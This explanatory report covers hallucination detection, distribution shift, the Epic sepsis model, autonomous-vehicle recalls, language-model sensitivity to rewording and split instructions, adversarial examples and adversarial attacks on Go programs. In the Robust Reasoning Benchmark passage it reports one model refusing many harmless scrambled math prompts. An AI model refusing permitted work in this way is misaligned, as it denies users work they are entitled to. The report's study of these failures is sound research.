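Semantic entropy did far worse on this benchmark than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The benchmark used five samples per question instead of ten, and many of its tasks have answers that are hard to group by meaning, such as code. On trivia questions semantic entropy reached 0.71 to 0.79, closer to the original result. But comparing the wording of the same five samples gave better averages than semantic entropy on all four models.

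The probes had an advantage because they trained on part of every dataset the benchmark tested them on. Access to activations wasn't enough, since CCS, which also uses them, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60. Results also varied by task. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 on tool use and 0.67 on summaries. Running time varied even more. In a test on up to 100 examples, semantic entropy took 444 seconds, including the time to generate the extra answers, and SAPLMA took less than 5.

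*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic-language contest that invited teams to adapt language models of up to 13 billion parameters to detect wrong answers without searching for evidence. On answers to new questions, the best AUROC was 0.77, whether or not the models that produced the answers were represented in the training data. The organisers had deliberately selected hard questions that often made models fabricate.

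The 0.90 for Obeso and colleagues' probe and the roughly 0.75 for the OpenHalDet probes are not directly comparable, because Obeso and colleagues scored individual names and dates, while OpenHalDet scores whole answers. Belikova and Rykov note that tests also differ in how they obtain errors. Some use errors that models made in ordinary use, some provoke errors by withholding information, and some plant them. Planted errors may leave traces that a detector can learn.

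A detector's score can also depend on the formula used to calculate it. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the false passages. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 when it was based on shared characters, and 0.75 on a new measure that accepts any mark lying inside a reference passage. They point out that a detector could get a perfect score on the new measure by marking just one character in each false passage.

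### Length as a shortcut

Detectors can rely on shortcuts too. Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a detector that responds to length can seem to recognise fabrication. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested length alone as a detector on two open models and three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation in length across ten answers had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. For Mistral 7B, average length had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. These figures slightly overstate how well length works, because they use the best length measure for each model. Variation in length scored only 0.61 on Mistral.

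The scores of some established detectors also correlate with answer length. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations differ across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other. Semantic entropy correlated at 0.44 and 0.63. These correlations do not prove that the detectors rely on length, because a model's uncertainty could make its answers both longer and more varied. The study also counted refusals as fabrications, and refusals may differ in length from ordinary answers.

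The problem is worse when researchers use a poor method to decide which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Long answers get low ROUGE scores even when correct, so a detector that responds to length agrees with the faulty labels. On one dataset, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral with ROUGE labels and 0.58 when a language model judged the answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. With ROUGE labels, repeating the sentences in the answers raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96, although repetition adds no information.

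### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, and that a detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 40 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. The same detector does much better where more claims are false:

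| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common false claims are. If developers make a model more reliable and keep the same detector, a larger share of the alarms will be false. The stronger probe on long answers caught 72% of fabrications and flagged 10% of correct items. If 5% of the items were false, about 28% of its alarms would be correct.

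The detector is still informative, because only 10 of the 865 claims it does not flag are false. That is an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% across all claims. Reducing false alarms would improve the reliability of its alarms more than catching more fabrications would. If the detector caught all 50 false claims, 34% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 40 but flagged only 5% of the true claims, 46% of its alarms would be right.

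A slower check can also follow a fast one. If a web-based checker as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' labelling system examined only the 135 flagged claims, it would correctly reject about 32 false claims and wrongly reject about 15 true ones. About 68% of the claims it rejected would be false, but the two steps together would miss 18 of the 50 false claims. This calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. An obscure but true fact could trigger a false alarm from both, because the model has rarely seen the name and the web has little information about it.

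## Why does a model that tested well fail on new data?

Probes trained on short answers did worse on long ones, and most other fitted models also lose accuracy when their data change. A held-out test gives no warning of this, because its cases come from the same source as the training data. For that source, a test on 10,000 images nearly always measures accuracy to within 2 percentage points. For a different source, classical theory offers only a limit on the change:

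|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ d(old, new)

Here d measures how much the two sources differ. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out that such limits are loose. If d is 0.3, a model that scored 95% on the old data could score anything from 65% to 100% on the new data.

### What each kind of shift does to errors

Covariate shift changes how often difficult cases appear in a model's data. Suppose a model misreads 2% of clear scans and 30% of grainy ones. Its overall error rate is 3.4% when 5% of the scans are grainy and 13.2% when 40% are, even though its error rate on each kind of scan is unchanged.

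A change in prevalence affects a medical test's alarms as it does a fabrication detector's. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy ones), and use it on 1,000 patients in each of two clinics:

| | 20% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
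| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

The test is right about 900 patients in each clinic, so a clinic that tracked only accuracy would not notice the difference. An alarm is nine times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of illness by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 in the first clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the second. A clinic that knows its own prevalence can therefore correct for a label shift without retraining the model.

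Concept shift changes which answers are correct, so some of a model's right answers become wrong. If doctors in the first clinic tighten their definition so that 30 of the 200 ill patients no longer count as ill, about 27 of the test's correct alarms become false, and the share of all alarms that are correct falls from 69% to 59%.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, then the leading object-recognition benchmark. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the classifiers would score as well on new images. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same labelling instructions. They also made a new test set for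 CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Recht and colleagues found that chance could change scores by only about 1 point either way, too little to explain the drop. If years of tuning had adapted the models to the particular images in the old test, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, they lost less than the older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7.

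The remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. When the researchers built a test from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. Small differences in how people select images can lower a model's score by 11 points, even when they are trying to reproduce the original selection.

The ObjectNet test, also from 2019, deliberately shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 75.9% on ImageNet and 25.9% on ObjectNet. BiT, a larger network first trained on another big photo collection, scored 86.2% and 52.0%. The drops are approximate because the ImageNet scores cover all of ImageNet's classes, while the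 ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 that the two tests share.

WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. It includes the satellite images and tissue slides used to test generative classifiers. The satellite images for training were taken from 2002 to 2013, and those for testing from 2016 to 2018. In another dataset, the wildlife photographs for testing come from automatic cameras that supplied no training images.

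### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' finding that models keep their ranking proved fairly general. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. They rescaled both with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). The models then lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model only along the line.

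To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, normally distributed data and linear classifiers. They proved that, in high dimensions, approximately

probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

where the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model at 84% falls to 76%, while one at 98% falls only to about 92%. This matches the observation that better models lose less.

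The proof assumes that the data change in a direction unrelated to the model. If the model relies on a shortcut and the shortcut stops working, the data have changed in exactly the respect that matters to the model. The line should then break down, and in several cases it does:

- On the WILDS tissue slides, models that all scored 95% at the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one.
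- Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. Noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave 0.93.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used coloured digits, some of them mislabelled. When networks memorised the wrong labels, those that did better on the old data did worse on the new data. Stopping training before they memorised the labels restored the usual trend.
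- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations can bend the line into a crescent. A method that estimates accuracy on new data from how often models agree then gives estimates that are too high.

### Groups hidden by the average

A model can become more accurate on average while becoming less accurate for most people. The straight line can therefore hide harmful shortcuts, although researchers often took it as evidence that they are rare in practice. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 patients, and a model upgrade lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% for 750 of them but raises it from 60% to 80% for the other 250. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5%, even though the model is now less accurate for three-quarters of the patients.

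Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing benchmarks. In one test, they trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the old data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 new images. They then used a program to search for new images on which this relation reversed, and it found 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

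A program that searches for a reversal may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. The correlation was still reversed, though less strongly when these models had a different type of architecture. It stayed positive on randomly chosen images and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the program had not simply picked out difficult cases. The group that the program found ranged from three-quarters of the X-rays to 6% of the images in a test where models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches.

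For the 55,000 images, the model with the best score at the old hospitals tended to be the wrong choice. This does not imply that accuracy on those images was low. It is also hard to identify what the images have in common. In the X-rays, the selected group differed from the rest in sex, race and some conditions of the lining of the lungs, but most datasets do not include this information.

Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a correlation should not count as spurious if it helps on average across new data. A developer who cares only about average accuracy can reasonably accept that, but it is a poor standard for a hospital, which also has to treat the patients for whom the correlation fails.

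### Equal scores, different rules

The line relates models with different scores, so it cannot help a developer choose between models with the same score. Those models can perform very differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues call the cause **underspecification**, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of several rules the model should learn. For instance, shape, size and position fitted the star-and-moon network's data equally well.

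Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. On ImageNet, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on images altered in such ways. On ObjectNet, a separate set of test images, two copies typically gave different answers for about half the images.

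The same thing happened in a medical system designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies whose confidence was almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the new one.

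Underspecification needs a different remedy from a shortcut that improves the model's score. If the best possible score requires the shortcut, as with the background in the cow and camel example, every well-trained copy should have the same fault, and the developer has to change the data or the objective. If the copies differ, some have already learned a better rule without losing test accuracy. The developer can find them by testing directly for the required behaviour, for example on images from a new camera, but has to know in advance which behaviour to test.

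### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside evaluations later found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

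A 2021 study led by Wong was among the first to report that Epic's sepsis model did worse than in Epic's own tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible reasons: the model did not generalise well between hospitals, Epic had judged it against labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis, and it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so such a cue can raise a test score without giving them any new information.

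Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Its internal tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At each one, they set the alarm at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
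| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The external AUROCs are broadly similar to Epic's. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the revision was an improvement. But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best specificity in the table, but because sepsis was much rarer there than at Oregon, a smaller share of its alarms were right.

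These figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. The AUROCs in the table cover each patient's whole visit, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alarms for each true case.

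The model's accuracy also depends on which definition of sepsis a hospital uses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits without showing the scores to doctors. The same scores had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions, and the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. With the definition used in training, one threshold caught 82.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of other patients, so only 11.4% of alarms were right. The model was also less accurate before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, when a warning would be most useful. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign of that suspicion.

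All the hospitals in both studies had trained or adjusted the model on their own patients, so the results do not show how well it works without that step. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Flooded roads and blinded cameras

Automated cars drive so many ordinary miles that rare conditions barely affect their average safety record. Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet of driverless taxis, calculates from 170 million miles that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. In spring 2026, it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

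The recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April, when an empty car entered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Floodwater carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). Another empty car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. Because the cars share their software, the US road safety regulator NHTSA estimated that all 3,791 had the defect (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*).

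Waymo's cars slowed down, so they had apparently detected the floodwater, and the fault may lie in how the software decided what to do next. It is unclear whether a lack of floods in the training data caused the failure. Waymo first responded by changing its maps and restricting where the cars drive in bad weather. These changes keep the cars away from unfamiliar conditions but don't make them better at handling those conditions. Later in 2026, Waymo issued another recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

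An NHTSA investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, concerns a clearer case of covariate shift. The system relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog and dust change their images. Tesla had added software to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, but according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it warned the driver too late or not at all in nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla later updated the software, but analysis indicated that the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

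## How much do small changes to the input upset current systems?

Small changes to the input, such as a different number in an arithmetic problem, a rewording, or an instruction split across two messages, can cause errors. Recent models handle new names and numbers almost perfectly, but they lose more accuracy when someone rewords a task or delivers it in pieces. An adversary who searches for a harmful change can often find one, even when the system otherwise rarely makes mistakes.

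### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

Researchers usually study small changes by making controlled edits to problems from an existing test and checking whether models still solve them. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) distinguishes this method from adversarial testing, which alters inputs to make the model fail, though the two overlap.

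The best-known example of the first kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Another set of problems included an added clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

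| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names, and adding an irrelevant clause hurt it far more than either. Models treated the clause as relevant, which is the opposite of their mistake on the car-wash question, where they overlooked an unstated requirement. But some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might also wonder whether to leave out the donated items.

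Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, but the results for names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, and for five of those the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant results. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested significance by treating each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. In a later version of their paper, they concede that their results are not significant under a test that allows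 for chance in both scores.

The effect is small for newer models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. It solved 18 problems only in their original form and 5 only in their altered form. Having the model write a program to do the arithmetic did not help, probably because it already did the arithmetic reliably. If it misunderstood a problem, its program still did the wrong calculation.

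Neither retest included irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops. The most similar recent test is harsher in some ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems. Each model was told how to undo the scrambling and which problem to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely coped. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, which is not evidence that it could not do the mathematics. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some kinds of scrambling.

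Rewording can still affect a strong model when it changes how the relations between facts are expressed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles about which object is in front of which. "A is in front of B" and "B is behind A" mean the same thing, so swapping them should not affect the answer. GPT-5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles in their original form. When the researchers replaced every statement with its converse, its results fell by about 12 percentage points on both of the study's measures. This drop is relative to sending the identical prompt again, which accounts for the small variation in a model's answers even when nothing changes. Shuffling the statements without rewording them lowered results by only 1 to 3 points.

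### Changes in what people ask

Researchers choose the edits in these tests, but users' requests also change on their own. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines 192 such shifts in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. It groups the English-language requests by date, place and type of user (how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it).

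For each shift, the researchers trained two copies of a small open model, one on requests from one group, such as users in Tokyo, and the other on requests from the group it would be tested on, such as users in California. Both copies learned from the answers OpenAI's models had given. Both then answered the same new requests from the second group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table shows how the copy with the mismatched training did, averaged over three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column gives the similarity between the two sets of requests, on a scale where random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

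| What differed | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The paper summarises these results as a "73% average loss", meaning that, on average, the mismatched copy lost 73% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, and a copy can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin.

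The similarity score does not explain the pattern. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different periods, but the mismatched copy lost twice as often when the type of user changed. The design of the comparisons may account for some of the difference. In the comparisons across time, the better-matched copy trained on requests from the whole period up to the test, including the earlier months used to train the mismatched copy, so their training data overlapped. In the comparisons across types of user, the two copies trained on requests from separate groups. Heavy users often reuse a template, so the matched copy may also have trained on requests very similar to those in the test.

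In the comparisons over time, losses tended to grow with the gap between training and use. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the requests and found that later ones tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. A company that trains a small model on its own customers' requests therefore has reason to update the model, especially when the company gains a new kind of customer. The experiment provides weaker evidence about large general assistants, whose developers train them on much more varied data.

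### Instructions spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

Laban and colleagues give the example of Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready, then explains that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60, so the answer appears to be three hours. In the last message, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore loses 8 an hour and gains only 12, so the right answer is five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to discard its earlier work.

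Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions across several messages reduced scores by an average of 39%, equivalent to a drop from 90 to 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 on arithmetic problems and from 97.8 to 36.3 on turning requests into commands for other software. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of the loss.

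The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They measured ability by the 90th percentile score across the ten runs, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, and good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success on any given run depended more on chance, which is a particular problem for agents that work over many steps.

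Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words helped with complete instructions but not much with split ones. Even at the lowest setting, small differences early in a conversation grew into a gap of about 30 points. Repeating all the earlier pieces with each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3 on four of the tasks, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

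According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. In Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than 6 points, because The Decoder describes the new loss as measured against a single message containing all the pieces, whereas the 39% was measured against the original instruction. If the baselines do differ, the older models lost about 36% on the newer basis, and the improvement was only about 3 points.

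Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is the models' fault. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the failures to models misunderstanding what the user wants rather than lacking ability, and recovers much of the lost performance by having another component rewrite the user's messages before the model answers. Laban and colleagues argue that their test is easier than real conversation, because the simulated users always supply everything the model needs and never change their minds. The scoring was also generous, since a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

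Training can remove much of the problem, at least in a small model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had the details it needed, then answer as it would have answered a complete instruction. Its score on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Real conversations can be harder in other ways. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. The later questions were follow-ups, not pieces of one instruction, so the score may have fallen partly because they were harder.

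### Why tiny changes can add up

None of the changes so far was chosen to exploit a particular model. An adversary who can choose the change can do much more damage with a much smaller one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why in the 2014 paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a linear model:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Suppose that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Moving one input by 0.01 changes the score by 0.001, which hardly matters. But an adversary who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. All 1,000 changes then push the score the same way:

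1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a fall in the score from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability from 62% to 38%. This reverses the decision, even though no input has changed by more than 0.01.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their total effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is typically about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The adversary's change has more than 30 times that effect, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. With weights of the same size, the adversary could shift the score by 150, while random changes would typically shift it by 0.4.

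Goodfellow and colleagues argued that image networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly, so the same reasoning applies. In their best-known example, a change too faint to see made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

### Fragile features that carry real information

The linear model shows how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. One possibility is that those patterns are meaningless quirks of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested an alternative in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*:

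1. They took ordinary training photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class. A picture of a cat, for instance, might now register as a dog while still looking like a cat.
3. They labelled the picture with the new class, "dog", and trained a fresh network only on pictures made this way.
4. They tested the fresh network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

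To a person, the images in the training set look mislabeled. The fresh network still classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for a network with normal training. Guessing would have got 10% right, so the alterations must have contained information that helps classify ordinary photographs.

In this version, the researchers chose each new class at random, so the visible content of a picture gave no useful information about its label. In a second version, they always changed each class to the next one on the list. A network that learned from the visible content would then have given the wrong answer every time. The fresh network still got about 44% of ordinary photographs right, so it must have learned from the faint patterns.

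The experiment implies that some fragile features predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. They differ from the letter on the fictional hospital's scans because they keep working on new photographs from the same source until someone deliberately alters them. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features, which helps explain why an altered image often fools several networks. But some adversarial examples are just quirks of one model. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

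The usual defence, adversarial training, changes what training minimises. Group DRO used the average loss in the worst group, and adversarial training uses the loss under the worst allowed change δ to each example:

choose parameters θ to minimise the average over examples of [max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

If fragile features carry real information, a network that stops using them should become less accurate on unaltered images. Madry and colleagues' results from 2017 fit this prediction. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 95% to 87%, while raising accuracy under a strong attack from almost nothing to about 46%.

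### Beating superhuman Go programs

An adversary can make a system fail by choosing unusual situations, without needing invisible changes to the input. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players could beat the attacker.

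In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played.

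Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in a 2024 paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* After each one, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-built examples of the encircling attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

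Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood the new attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were still forms of encirclement, so the programs had learned to handle particular versions of the strategy without learning the general idea. Go should favour defenders because the rules are fixed, the programs are far stronger than people, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

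### Average case and worst case

An ordinary test samples changes that are likely to occur and measures how often the model fails. An adversarial test looks for the worst result among a set of allowed changes. Suppose one change in a million makes a model fail. A test with 5,000 random changes has a 99.5% chance of finding no failure, and that result fairly describes ordinary use. But someone who can search for the harmful change may still find it and use it every time. KataGo's ordinary opponents almost never attempted the encircling strategy, so its record against them was very little evidence of whether it could defend against it.

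A system that passes an adversarial test may still do badly in ordinary use, because the test may not cover the changes that occur in practice. An image classifier that nobody can fool by changing each pixel by 0.01 may fail with a new camera, which changes most pixels by more than that. It may also be less accurate on unaltered images, as Madry and colleagues' network was.

The two kinds of result also justify different degrees of confidence. Larger random samples make an estimate of the average failure rate more precise. An unsuccessful attack shows only that this particular search found no failure, unless someone can prove that no allowed change causes one. For example, the defended Go programs passed against some of the old attackers but failed against new ones.

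## How can a system tell that its inputs have changed?

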